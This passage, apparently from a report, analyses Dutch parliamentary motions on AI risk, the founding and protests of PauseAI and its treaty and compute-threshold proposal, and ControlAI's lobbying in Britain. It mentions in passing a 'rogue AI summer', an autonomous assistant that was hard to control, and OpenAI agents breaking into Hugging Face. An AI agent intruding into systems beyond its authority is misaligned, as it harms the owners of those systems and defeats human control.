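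The ministers can fairly claim to have given the House the international AI strategy it asked for, but they have much weaker grounds for claiming that they designed it to counter disruptive autonomous systems. The government promises to report on progress only every two years, even though it admits in the same document that AI is developing faster than countries can agree on rules for using it.

### An AI council

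While the government was still working on the strategy, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra proposed a council of independent experts that would regularly advise it on the opportunities and risks of AI, without waiting for a minister to ask. Their *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* (Kathmann and Six Dijkstra, 2025), tabled on 29 September 2025, describes AI as a blind spot of the government. Such a council could, for instance, have written about loss of control in 2026 even if the ministries preferred to avoid the subject.

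The House adopted the motion on 2 October, four weeks before the election. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie* (2025) lists ten parties in favour, including GroenLinks-PvdA, D66, NSC and the PVV. The VVD, the CDA, BBB, JA21 and FVD opposed the council, although a VVD member had co-sponsored the 2024 motion.

The council resembles the coordination centre that the House rejected in 2023, but it would only advise, whereas the centre would also have helped ministries make policy. The two votes suggest that whether a party was in government mattered at least as much as its opinion of AI. D66 and the ChristenUnie voted against the centre when they were in government and for the council when they were in opposition. BBB, a farmers' party, voted for the centre in opposition and against the council in government. Not every party fits this pattern. JA21 switched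 sides without ever having been in government, and the CDA opposed both proposals, once in government and once in opposition.

New institutions also divided the House more than studies and strategies did. Nearly everyone agreed in 2023 and 2024 that the government should encourage research, list harms and think about diplomacy. A council or centre, however, needs staff and a budget, and it may embarrass ministers. The strategy of July 2026 does not mention an AI council, but this is weak evidence about the fate of the motion because the government excluded domestic measures from the strategy. The government did say that it was setting up an AI competence centre for the civil service, but such a centre would help officials use AI and not be independent of them.

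### Access to frontier models

By the summer of 2026, members were more worried about who controls the best AI models than about whether those models can be controlled at all. The cabinet had been moving in the same direction. In one letter, the government called AI the focus of a geopolitical power struggle and gave this as a reason to work towards safe and reliable AI development. In 2025, the Advisory Council on International Affairs recommended that the cabinet keep European rules for technology companies while helping European industry to grow, and the government accepted that advice.

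On 16 June 2026 Felix Klos of D66 and Laurens Dassen, the only member for Volt, tabled *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen* (Klos and Dassen, 2026). They argued that access to AI should not depend on the unilateral decisions of other countries. They asked the government to lead, with European partners, in creating the conditions for developing frontier models, the most capable models of their time, in Europe. Building them would take computing power, research and talent. The next day *Motie van het lid Kathmann* (Kathmann, 2026) asked for scenarios of how much space and computing power the Netherlands would need for a strong position in AI.

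These requests are hard to reconcile with the 2024 motion, which Kathmann had signed. A European alternative makes sense to somebody who fears that a foreign government will cut off access to AI, but somebody who fears that frontier models will escape human control sees another developer joining the race, which makes it harder to slow down. Supporters of a European model could reply that a developer under European law would be more careful than its American and Chinese rivals, and that a country with its own models has more influence on international rules. That reply works only if the European developer can accept being slower than its rivals. If Europe builds frontier models to keep up, its developers will also be under pressure to save time on testing. Klos and Dassen did not ask for safety conditions in their motion.

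Dassen also wanted the European Union to discuss AI's effects on society. At the end of June, after a committee debate on innovation, officials were preparing written answers to his questions on AI, according to *Beantwoording vragen Volt over AI* (Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, 2026). On 2 July he tabled the final version of a motion for an extra European summit devoted entirely to AI, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026). He wrote that the cabinet saw no need for such a summit and had misread the situation. The summit would cover the economy, security and society. Dassen did not mention loss of control, though heads of government could discuss it under security.

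These three motions show which problems concerned some of the House's most active members on AI in the weeks before the strategy came out. Any member can table a motion, so they are not evidence of what the House as a whole thought.

The strategy reached parliament at the start of what the Observatory later called the "rogue AI summer", too early to cover most of that summer's incidents. Members continued to ask about dependence after it appeared. One set of questions was about a decision that the members thought showed how easily access to advanced AI could become a means of political pressure. The Dutch government answered that nobody had told it about the decision in advance. It agreed that the Netherlands depended on American providers for the most advanced AI, and referred to the new strategy. Earlier in the year, the member Zwinkels had also asked about an autonomous assistant that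 seemed hard to control.

### Whether campaigners caused the motions

The Observatory can reasonably claim some influence on the motion of March 2023. In opinion articles, it had already asked the Dutch government to fund more AI safety research, which is almost exactly what Dekker-Abdulaziz requested. It had also met several members of parliament and their assistants before its first debate, and it had a volunteer lobbyist as well as a media strategist. The best clue is Dekker-Abdulaziz's use of "AI alignment" and "AI safety research". Campaigners and technical researchers used these terms, but they do not appear in the WRR's recommendations, so she must have picked them up elsewhere.

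She need not have picked up these terms from the Observatory. Amsterdam researchers used them too, ChatGPT had been available for four months, and newspapers in many countries were writing about the dangers of AI. The Observatory would also not have given her such a broad definition of alignment, and a campaigner who helped write the motion would probably have mentioned AGI or human control.

On 25 January 2023, two months before she tabled the motion, Dekker-Abdulaziz chaired a long committee debate on the cabinet's response to the WRR report, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). Only four members attended. The debate gave her an obvious reason to think of the report when she wrote about AI, even if she remembered it as saying more about alignment than it did. The same document names Kamminga as the committee's regular chair, so the chairwoman whom the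 Observatory met in 2022 may have been someone other than Dekker-Abdulaziz, and that meeting is at best indirect evidence of contact with her.

The debate with Stuart Russell cannot have caused any of the motions of April 2023. The Observatory reported that the House had passed the research motion before the debate, and the House voted on the other three on the same day. The Observatory also did not claim credit for any motion in that report, although it wanted to persuade other groups to organise similar events and so had good reason to mention a motion it had brought about.

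The timing of the 2024 motion is more favourable to the campaigners. Rajkowski was one of two politicians on the panel at the Russell debate, and both asked for a follow-up meeting. Her own motion from before the debate was about the harmful effects of using AI, and the motion she signed a year later was also about people losing control of it. One would expect this change if the debate had made an impression on her.

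However, the lead sponsor, Six Dijkstra, became a member only after the election of November 2023, several months after that debate. Rajkowski was one of three people who signed the first version, and the other politician on the panel, Lammert van Raan, signed none of the six motions. A sponsor could also have taken the idea of loss of control from other sources, such as the Rathenau Instituut's December 2023 study of generative AI, which explained existential risk, or the international summits on AI safety that governments had begun to hold. Even if the Observatory contributed to Rajkowski's support, the motion would almost certainly have passed without her signature, since only one party voted against it.

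An early draft from a campaigner, or a statement by one of the sponsors about where the idea came from, would be much better evidence than the order of events. Without such evidence, the record supports at most the claim that the Observatory helped introduce a few members to the subject while ChatGPT was bringing it to the attention of the wider public.

The campaigners' distinctive concerns had even less influence on the later motions. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra said the AI council was needed because the government lacked knowledge, and they wanted advice on the opportunities of AI as well as the risks. The motion by Klos and Dassen would help Europe build the kind of system that PauseAI wants companies to stop developing.

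## The founding of PauseAI and its first protests

Joep Meindertsma was running a software company, Ontola, when he started PauseAI in Utrecht in the spring of 2023. He had earlier co-founded Argu, an online platform meant to involve people in political decisions, according to *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast episode on which he was the guest. Volpicelli (2023), in the Politico article *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, traced Meindertsma's concern about AI to a talk by Nick Bostrom.

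For about seven years Meindertsma found AI safety interesting but did not expect it to matter in his lifetime. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 helped change his mind. He told the Clearer Thinking podcast that he cried every few days for about two months, and compared this to coming to terms with being diagnosed with a dangerous disease. He was also frustrated that people who said they believed in the risk did not act as if they did. At 31, he put his job on hold to build a movement that would get them to contact their politicians. A year later, the podcast still introduced him as the company's chief executive.

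*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the movement's name to an open letter of March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which has since become PauseAI's largest single funder, used the letter to ask AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by late May, but the companies showed no sign of stopping.

### April or May, Brussels or London

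PauseAI dates its founding to May 2023, but Volpicelli wrote on 24 May that the group had launched a month earlier. The foundation behind PauseAI did not exist until February 2024, so there is no founding deed from 2023 to confirm either date.

Volpicelli's date has the advantage that he recorded it at the time. The group already had about 140 members on Discord, an online chat service, and had organised protests in three cities. This must have taken some weeks, so Meindertsma probably opened the Discord group in late April or the first days of May. May is still a fair date for PauseAI's first public appearance.

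PauseAI protested in London and San Francisco before it demonstrated at Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May. Its history wrongly calls the Brussels demonstration its first public action, and Meindertsma told the podcast the same. PauseAI's own list of past protests includes protests outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The list marks two later events as "not officially PauseAI" but not these. Volpicelli also reported that the group had already held protests in both cities. Brussels may have been the first protest that Meindertsma took part in himself.

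### Five people outside Microsoft

Volpicelli counted five protesters in Brussels, while Meindertsma later remembered seven. One of the five, Ruben Dieleman, worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, so the two Dutch campaigns were in contact from the start. Another was a robotics student who would not give his name. Most of the group worked in technology or had a background in AI safety.

PauseAI (2023) said it chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing against Google and Anthropic. PauseAI argued that this competition rewarded companies for making their systems more capable and for spending as little effort as possible on safety. Microsoft was also hosting an event on AI that day. In response, Microsoft said that it was optimistic about AI and that everyone who developed or used it had a duty to do so responsibly.

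The protesters wanted governments, and the European Union in particular, to organise a summit on the dangers of AI and to pause its development until society was prepared. They reasoned that no company would give up its competitive position voluntarily, so governments would have to impose a pause. But a government has the same reason not to go first, so countries would have to agree to pause together.

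One protester carried a placard saying that a 10 per cent risk of extinction was not acceptable. PauseAI wrote in its press release that half of AI researchers put the risk from superhuman AI at 10 per cent or more, and asked whether readers would board an aeroplane if half of its engineers saw the same chance of a crash. The comparison explains well why an unlikely disaster can be a reason to stop. But it makes the number look firmer than it is, because AI researchers are guessing about a machine that nobody has built, without the test flights and past crashes that aircraft engineers can use.

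Few people attended the protest, but members of the European Parliament had made a similar demand the month before, calling for an international conference on AI. Meindertsma had arranged to meet a European Commission official on the day of the protest, but the meeting was postponed.

In its guide for organisers, PauseAI claims that even one protester can have a big impact, especially with some media attention. The Brussels protest showed that a small group could get that attention, since five people got an article in Politico. In April 2024, however, Meindertsma said that journalists had covered the early protests well but later ones hardly at all, because the story was no longer new. By then, PauseAI was putting more effort into recruiting members and had about 800 people on Discord.

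### The Hague and Bletchley Park

PauseAI held its first Dutch protest in The Hague on 11 August 2023. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, had announced it for 4 to 5 p.m. at Wijnhaven, and later reported that the protesters gave speeches, handed out flyers and talked to residents. They asked the Dutch government to give priority to reducing the risks of AI.

The Hague was also one of seven locations in six countries where PauseAI and its partners planned protests for 21 October, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) confirmed that the international protests went ahead. Nobody seems to have published a turnout for either date in The Hague, but both protests must have been small, because six months later Meindertsma estimated that the largest PauseAI protest so far, in any country, had drawn perhaps 20 people.

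On 1 November 2023 PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government was opening the first international AI safety summit. This was the kind of meeting the group had demanded in Brussels less than six months earlier. Its small protests probably did not bring about the summit, since much more powerful people were also asking for international talks.

A summit also proved much easier to get than a treaty. After three summits, PauseAI (2025) acknowledged that none had produced anything legally binding.

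### The article in Time

Before the British summit, Otto Barten and Meindertsma made the case in Time magazine for a pause. They argued that AI research is intellectual work, so an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people could also improve AI. The improved system could then make further improvements, and the process might end in a superintelligence far beyond human ability. If its goal conflicted with human interests, it might drive humans extinct as a side effect, as humans have done to many animal species.

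They gave two reasons not to rely on alignment. First, engineers could not yet make large models reliably do what anyone wanted. Second, even if engineers could, people disagreed about what goals a superintelligence should have, and the chief executives of a few companies might end up deciding.

The step from human-level AI to superintelligence is the least certain. Barten and Meindertsma wrote that there were no scientifically established limits to self-improvement, but progress could still be slow, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

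A reader of the article on the effective altruism forum objected to another step in the argument, Barten and Meindertsma's comparison of humanity to a chess player who cannot predict Magnus Carlsen's moves but can predict that Carlsen will win. The reader pointed out that a weak player can beat an excellent chess program that starts without its queen, and that we know Carlsen would win only because he has a record of past games. Another reader answered that an AI system would start with its own advantages in knowledge and speed. Both points are reasonable, and together they show that the outcome depends not only on intelligence but also on what the system can reach at the start, such as money, weapons and other computers.

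Barten and Meindertsma wanted governments to ban the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. The United States and Britain could do this quickly by themselves because the leading companies were based there. Other countries, including China, would have to join later, and the British summit seemed a good occasion to sign a treaty.

### The treaty and the agency

PauseAI has since set this out in a formal proposal. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) wants every United Nations member state to sign the treaty. Four months later it added that the usual way of making treaties was too slow. The new process would have to include the United States and China, move fast and not allow any single country a veto. These conditions are hard to combine, because if the treaty cannot work without the United States and China, either country can block it by staying away, whatever the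 voting rules.

The treaty would set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would approve or refuse training runs above a certain size and decide whether developers could release the finished models. Before a release, independent testers would look for dangerous capabilities. PauseAI does not want to rely entirely on these tests, because they can miss things. Meindertsma also objects to rules that apply only at release, since a dangerous model could leak or cause damage inside the company before then.

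PauseAI and the Observatory's treaty proposal list much the same ways of finding secret training runs, such as tracking chips and inspecting data centres. PauseAI also wants to inspect chip factories and encourage employees to report violations.

### The threshold

In its proposal, PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example of the model size at which a developer would need the agency's approval. This is very low, since the largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 and university researchers now train models of that size.

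Above the higher limit, a developer could train a general AI system only if its safety was guaranteed. A model exceeds that limit if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It has more than 10^12 parameters.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 operations.
- Its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion fragments, would take 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That would exceed the limit of 10^25, even though the model has only a tenth of the parameters in the first condition. With half as much text, it would fall below the limit, and the outcome would depend on the third condition.

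That condition was vague in 2024. In the February 2025 version, PauseAI replaced it with an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about that much. The condition matters more as algorithms improve. The rules would not cover specialised systems, such as programs that recognise cancer in medical images.

By August 2026, PauseAI's Czech branch wanted to block models more powerful than GPT-5, rather than GPT-4, according to the technology site Lupa.cz. The change is practical, because the public already uses models stronger than GPT-4 and PauseAI does not want to ban what is in use. But it weakens the claim that any particular threshold separates safe models from dangerous ones. PauseAI's stronger argument is that nobody can predict which dangerous capabilities the next model will have, so it is safest to stop at the current level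 of development.

PauseAI's most far-reaching ideas are for a time when training becomes cheap enough to do at home. Governments might then have to restrict the publication of more efficient training methods, as they restrict illegal pornography, and limit improvements in computer hardware. For the shorter term, PauseAI proposes banning training on copyrighted material and making developers liable when their systems help people commit crimes. It says one advantage of the copyright ban is that it would slow progress.

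### When a pause could end

The pause would last until developers can build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. If nobody ever solves the alignment problem, PauseAI wants the ban on training to be permanent.

On the podcast, Meindertsma defined safe as "provably safe", meaning mathematically guaranteed not to do very dangerous things, such as resist being switched off or help make a biological weapon. The host, Spencer Greenberg, doubted that any useful system could meet this standard. A company can use a program that finds security holes to repair its own software, but a criminal can use the same program to break into someone else's. The program cannot determine who owns the code, so making it safe would require removing the ability altogether. Greenberg added that a flashlight is not provably safe either, since someone could use it to hit a person.

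Meindertsma conceded most of this. He did not know how to build a provably safe system, how to define one exactly or whether one was possible. He said it might be enough if a system could not escape human control, and that experts would have to work out the standard. He was more confident that current systems were unsafe, because users had found ways around the restrictions on almost every language model. These workarounds show that developers cannot fully control their models, but not that the models could cause a catastrophe.

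Meindertsma mainly defended a pause without a clear end by arguing that governments could lift it if they came to regret it, but could not undo the creation of a superhuman intelligence. This is a good reason to accept some vagueness, but a pause also causes some harm that nobody can reverse, such as the deaths of patients before AI helps to find a treatment, and an agency with power over the world's chips might be hard to abolish. The argument is therefore convincing only to people who think the risk of catastrophe is fairly high, as Meindertsma does. In 2024 he put the chance that the next training run would produce a dangerous system at more than 1 per cent.

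Unlike the Observatory's conditional treaty, PauseAI's proposal would stop development before anyone had found a specific danger.

### Cheating and rivals

The most common objection to a pause is that responsible companies and countries would obey it while reckless ones overtook them. Meindertsma agreed that this could happen if governments only threatened companies with fines. He wanted governments to make forbidden training physically difficult by controlling the supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses ASML's machines to make nearly all advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones AI developers buy. Governments that controlled these companies' sales could keep the hardware from anyone who refused to pause.

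This answer works better against a small group of outlaws than against a large country, because a start-up cannot build its own chip industry. China already has strong reasons to try, and a pause would give it another. Chips that developers already own would also keep working, so controls on new sales would become effective only as that hardware wore out or became outdated. Until then, inspectors would have to monitor existing data centres.

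In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tan raised a more technical problem. When PauseAI started, developers improved their models mainly by using more computation in training. They can now also improve a finished model's results by letting it use more computation on each question. A model could therefore stay below a training limit and still become more capable afterwards. PauseAI's proposal covers some of this, because the agency would also test models before release and control of chips limits any kind of computation. But tests before release could not detect improvements that users discovered later.

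American opposition is the largest obstacle. At a summit in India in February 2026, a White House adviser said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, responded in the European Parliament that countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that European privacy law had changed how companies worldwide handle data. He also argued that Europe has leverage through ASML, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

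Neither emissions cuts nor European privacy law is a good precedent for a pause. A country that cuts its emissions helps the climate a little even if the United States does not cut its own, but a pause that excludes the United States does not stop the leading companies there. Companies obey European privacy law because they want European customers, but this gives them no reason to stop training models in California. The point about ASML is more relevant, since a company in California needs chips made with Dutch machines.

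### From Utrecht to an international federation

PauseAI grew mostly outside the Netherlands. In May 2024, it organised protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Norway. Time covered the protests in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024). A round of protests in February 2025 also included Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The organisation is now a federation of local chapters. According to PauseAI, a paid executive team at PauseAI Global coordinates them and decides on strategy and money. Fournes, who leads the team, was a machine learning engineer before he became head of PauseAI France. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, the French branch under him held protests that featured in about 30 news articles.

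PauseAI's website lists leaders for ten national chapters, from Canada to Nigeria, but none for the Netherlands. It lists the head of PauseAI UK with the central leadership. A Frenchman and his international staff run the campaign and answer to the foundation's Dutch board, which still consists of Meindertsma, Barten and Van den Ingh. The foundation has its address in Zeist, near Utrecht.

PauseAI has formally withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, over her public attacks on the character of people who work on advanced AI. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI said that it criticises such people's actions but not their character, and called attacks on character incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence.

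Several readers thought PauseAI was right to cut ties with Elmore, but some of them disliked its reasoning. They replied that judging someone's character is not a form of violence and that people need to warn each other about leaders they cannot trust. PauseAI could have argued more narrowly that a movement hoping to win over AI researchers has a practical reason not to insult them.

### Conduct rules and the attack of April 2026

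Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest promises to follow a code of conduct. PauseAI asks protesters to avoid physical and verbal aggression, not to provoke it in others, and to treat police and bystanders with respect. The movement also rejects civil disobedience that breaks the law. Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled two activists who wanted it. They founded the group Stop AI in 2024 and took part in protests against OpenAI.

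On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had used PauseAI's public Discord server.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described the suspect's activity on its Discord server. He had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role in PauseAI, attended none of its events and received no support from it. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, until others realised that investigators might need them. Discord later banned him from its service, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

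Goldman found a message from December 2025 in which the suspect wrote that "it's time to actually act". The suspect had also joined Stop AI's online forum. Stop AI said he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody advocates violence. PauseAI, by contrast, claimed that people who fear for their future are more dangerous when they have no peaceful movement to join. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies extremism directed against technology, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force.

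One case is not enough to settle the disagreement between Weiss-Blatt and PauseAI. There is no evidence that the suspect got the idea of violence from PauseAI's server, and he may have been drawn to the server because he was already afraid. But for two years he had access to a moderated community that offered peaceful things to do, and if the accusation is true, that did not restrain him. PauseAI can fairly deny responsibility for what he did, but his case does not support its claim that the movement prevents violence.

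### Turnout from Amsterdam to London

PauseAI (2025) counted about 25 people at a protest in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025. The protesters wanted the Dutch government to let ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept independent inspection and demand the same from their own business customers. TSMC would then have to require a commitment from Nvidia, and Nvidia from OpenAI. PauseAI pointed out that ASML already refuses to supply some countries for national security reasons.

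The demand is more specific than anything in the House's motions, and the Netherlands could act on it without waiting for a global treaty. Doing so would also set a small country against the American government and the largest American technology companies. The Dutch government proposed nothing so drastic in its international AI strategy seven months later.

The protests abroad grew larger. Around 100 people demonstrated outside the European Parliament in Brussels in February 2026, after the meeting at which Fournes spoke. On 28 February more than 300 marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026), which called the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. The marchers asked the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. Both figures come from the organisers.

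PauseAI UK organised the London march with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the harm current AI products do, and with other organisations. People affected by AI systems spoke at the event. The coalition shows that the two camps in the dispute over AI risk can march together, at least when they share a target. Some marchers had come for reasons other than extinction, so the turnout overstates the number of people prepared to demonstrate against existential risk alone.

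The organisers of a protest in Prague on 31 August 2026 had hoped for at least 500 people, but Lupa.cz estimated that no more than a few dozen came. Its reporter found the speeches badly prepared and thought their strongly left-wing tone would put off people in the political centre. PauseAI wants support from across the political spectrum, but its rules on violence and respect do not help local chapters choose speakers.

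PauseAI UK marched through London again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported hundreds of protesters, which is too imprecise to tell whether the march was bigger than the one in February.

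## Why AI-risk advocacy became visible in the Netherlands

PauseAI began in Utrecht, although it now draws its biggest crowds in London and has a French chief executive. The Netherlands already had a foundation campaigning on AI risk. There are at least five possible explanations: a small press, a parliament where members can easily propose motions, a dense effective altruism community, a tradition of direct action, and chance. If any of the first four is correct, other countries with the same feature should have produced similar campaigns.

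### A small press

The Existential Risk Observatory's first year shows how a small press could help advocacy become visible. The national papers ran only seven other articles on existential risk from AI, so the Observatory's two opinion articles raised the total by 29 per cent. Newspapers also still matter to Dutch readers. In the survey reported in *Burgerperspectieven 2026* (2026), people ranked traditional media as most important for forming their opinions, alongside their own experiences and the people they know.

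A small press probably helped the Observatory get noticed in The Hague, but it does not explain why anyone started a campaign. If a small press were enough, a few determined writers could have done the same in Denmark or Norway. The Observatory's count covers only Dutch papers, so it doesn't show whether anyone there tried. The explanation also fits PauseAI badly, since Politico ran an article on its protest in Brussels and its founder co-wrote one for Time, and neither publication is Dutch.

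### Thousands of motions

Members of the House of Representatives table motions on almost everything, as the Tweede Kamer's annual figures show:

| Year | Tabled | Voted on | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,010 | 4,146 | 2,269 |
| 2023 | 3,485 | 2,941 | 1,630 |
| 2024 | 3,978 | 3,305 | 2,078 |
| 2025 | 4,440 | 3,888 | 2,373 |

From 2023 to 2025 the House adopted 6,081 motions. Only two, or about one in 3,000, came close to the campaigners' concerns: one on AI safety research and one on people losing control of autonomous systems. Five of the six main AI motions in those years passed, but this success rate was not unusually high. The House adopted 60 per cent of all motions it voted on, and at that rate at least five out of six would pass by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

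MPs tabled fewer motions around 2000, about 1,000 a year, according to Bontenbal's *Voorstel van het lid Bontenbal tot wijziging van het Reglement van Orde* (2024). Bontenbal, who led the Christian Democratic CDA, complained that MPs too often used motions to make a statement to their own supporters rather than to change policy. He proposed limiting each party to 150 motions a year, plus one for each of its MPs, and to two in most debates. Only his own party voted for the proposal, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen Wijziging van het Reglement van Orde* (2025), although the chair agreed that MPs tabled far too many motions.

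His limits would still have allowed many motions on AI. Volt, which then had two members, could have tabled 152 motions a year. Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled two motions in the debate where she asked for safety research, which would also have been within the limit per debate.

If AI-risk advocacy became visible in the Netherlands because motions are easy to pass, countries whose parliaments pass fewer of them should have fewer parliamentary documents about AI risk, even if their politicians are just as worried. Belgium would be a good test. Its Chamber of Representatives also has 150 members from many parties, but it adopted only 14 resolutions between October 2024 and October 2025, according to De Kamer. A Belgian resolution is not quite the same as a Dutch motion, but that difference can't account for the whole gap in numbers.

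This explanation accounts well for the parliamentary record but poorly for the campaigns themselves. The Observatory started almost two years before the first of these motions. British campaigners have also become prominent in their parliament by asking politicians to sign a statement, even though small parties face high barriers there.

### The effective altruism community

The Netherlands has more effective altruists for its size than most countries. Surveys suggest this, as do attendance figures posted in the discussion of OscarD's calculation. Those figures list 61 participants from the Netherlands and 95 from Germany, so the Netherlands had about three times as many per inhabitant as Germany. Britain had 675, about three times as many per inhabitant as the Netherlands.

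Density as an explanation for campaigns does not fit Estonia well. Estonia had by far the highest rate in the 2022 survey, but its main contribution to AI-risk advocacy was Jaan Tallinn's money rather than a campaign. The explanation fits Britain somewhat better, since Britain has a large community and now a larger campaign than the Netherlands.

Dutch effective altruists gave the Observatory contacts and an audience, but many people in the movement distrusted publicity. A dense community helps a campaign survive once someone has started it. It may also make it more likely that someone starts one, in which case chance would explain less of why the advocacy became visible in the Netherlands.

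### Direct action

Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that began in Britain, blocked the A12 motorway in The Hague day after day in September 2023 to protest against fossil-fuel subsidies. The police detained well over a thousand people on the first day. The movement suspended the blockades in October, after the House had passed a motion asking the government for scenarios for ending the subsidies.

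PauseAI took few of its tactics or people from this tradition, which suggests that the tradition did not produce it. The group held its first Dutch protest in The Hague a month before the long blockade, and few people came. It rejects illegal civil disobedience, which was central to the motorway blockade. Most of the people at its Brussels protest worked in technology or had a background in AI safety.

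The Dutch tradition of direct action also does not predict where PauseAI grew. PauseAI protested in London, San Francisco and Brussels before it protested in the Netherlands, and its largest protests have been in London. If a British tradition of direct action accounts for the London protests, then such a tradition cannot explain what was special about the Netherlands.

### Two Dutch founders

Coincidence looks like a weak explanation for why Otto Barten and Joep Meindertsma both lived in the Netherlands. About 2 per cent of the combined population of the European Union, Britain, the United States and Canada lives there. If ten people in those countries founded campaigns like theirs, and founders were spread evenly by population, the chance that at least two of the ten would live in the Netherlands is 1.6 per cent.

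Founders of AI-risk groups are unlikely to be spread evenly across the population, because most people have never thought about existential risk. If ten founders were distributed like the respondents to the 2024 effective altruism survey, 5.8 per cent of whom lived in the Netherlands, the chance that at least two would live there would be 11 per cent. The number ten is invented, and neither founder need have been an effective altruist, but the calculation shows that chance and a dense community could both have contributed. People would also have asked the same question about Belgium or Sweden if two founders had lived there, so the chance that some small country would stand out is higher.

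The foundings of the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI may not have been independent. An Observatory employee stood with Meindertsma outside Microsoft's Brussels office in May 2023, so PauseAI had help from an existing Dutch campaign within weeks of its founding.

If chance were the explanation, we would expect no pattern among similar countries, and we would expect the campaigns not to stay particularly Dutch once other people joined. The second expectation holds fairly well, since the Observatory expanded to the United States and PauseAI grew mostly abroad. The Observatory said it had started in the Netherlands because its founders had a network there. A small press and an accessible parliament then helped a few people get attention quickly. The founders' network and these local conditions together fit the evidence better than any single national trait.

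### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

All five explanations depend on the assumption that the Netherlands was unusual, but Dassen, one of the House members most concerned about AI, saw little sign of this there. He wrote that politicians discussed the opportunities and risks almost entirely in the abstract and made few concrete proposals.

In Britain, by comparison, the non-profit ControlAI has lobbied systematically to prevent the development of superintelligence. It sends members of parliament unsolicited meeting requests, briefs those who accept on the risk of extinction, and asks them to support a public statement. It then encourages supporters to speak out and take action in parliament. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims more than 110 supporters among British lawmakers and says the campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords.

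The statement describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It also cites the Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads who have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. None of the Dutch motions that members were asked to support was this explicit.

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after it began contacting politicians, ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings. About three employees did the work in parliament. Of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign before a meeting, 48.5 per cent signed.

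That rate applies only to politicians who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different undecided politician, they would have produced about 78 signatories at that rate. The remaining 47 or so must have signed without a meeting or before one began.

lgonza and the co-author concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns they had found. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI employees helped found. Much of their data came from ControlAI, which could also comment on the draft. They disclosed all this and invited criticism, but it is not an independent assessment.

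The result also depends on whom they counted. ControlAI's 125 signatories include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords. That leaves about 47 members of the Commons, or 7 per cent of its 650 seats. Zero Hour campaigns for a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union. Their yearly averages look rather different when only members of the Commons count:

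| Campaign | Duration | All signatories per year | Commons members per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 12 months | 87 | 87 |

Zero Hour did this with one or two people working on parliament, but it also had more than 75,000 registered supporters and a subject politicians already knew. The People's Pledge could draw on strong existing opposition to the European Union, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI's subject was far newer, so its performance is still impressive, though less clearly exceptional than the total of 125 suggests.

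Collecting signatures is also far from passing a law. In March 2026 a group of MPs from several parties tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by the time of the assessment. According to government records, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its supporters from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

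### Early or effective

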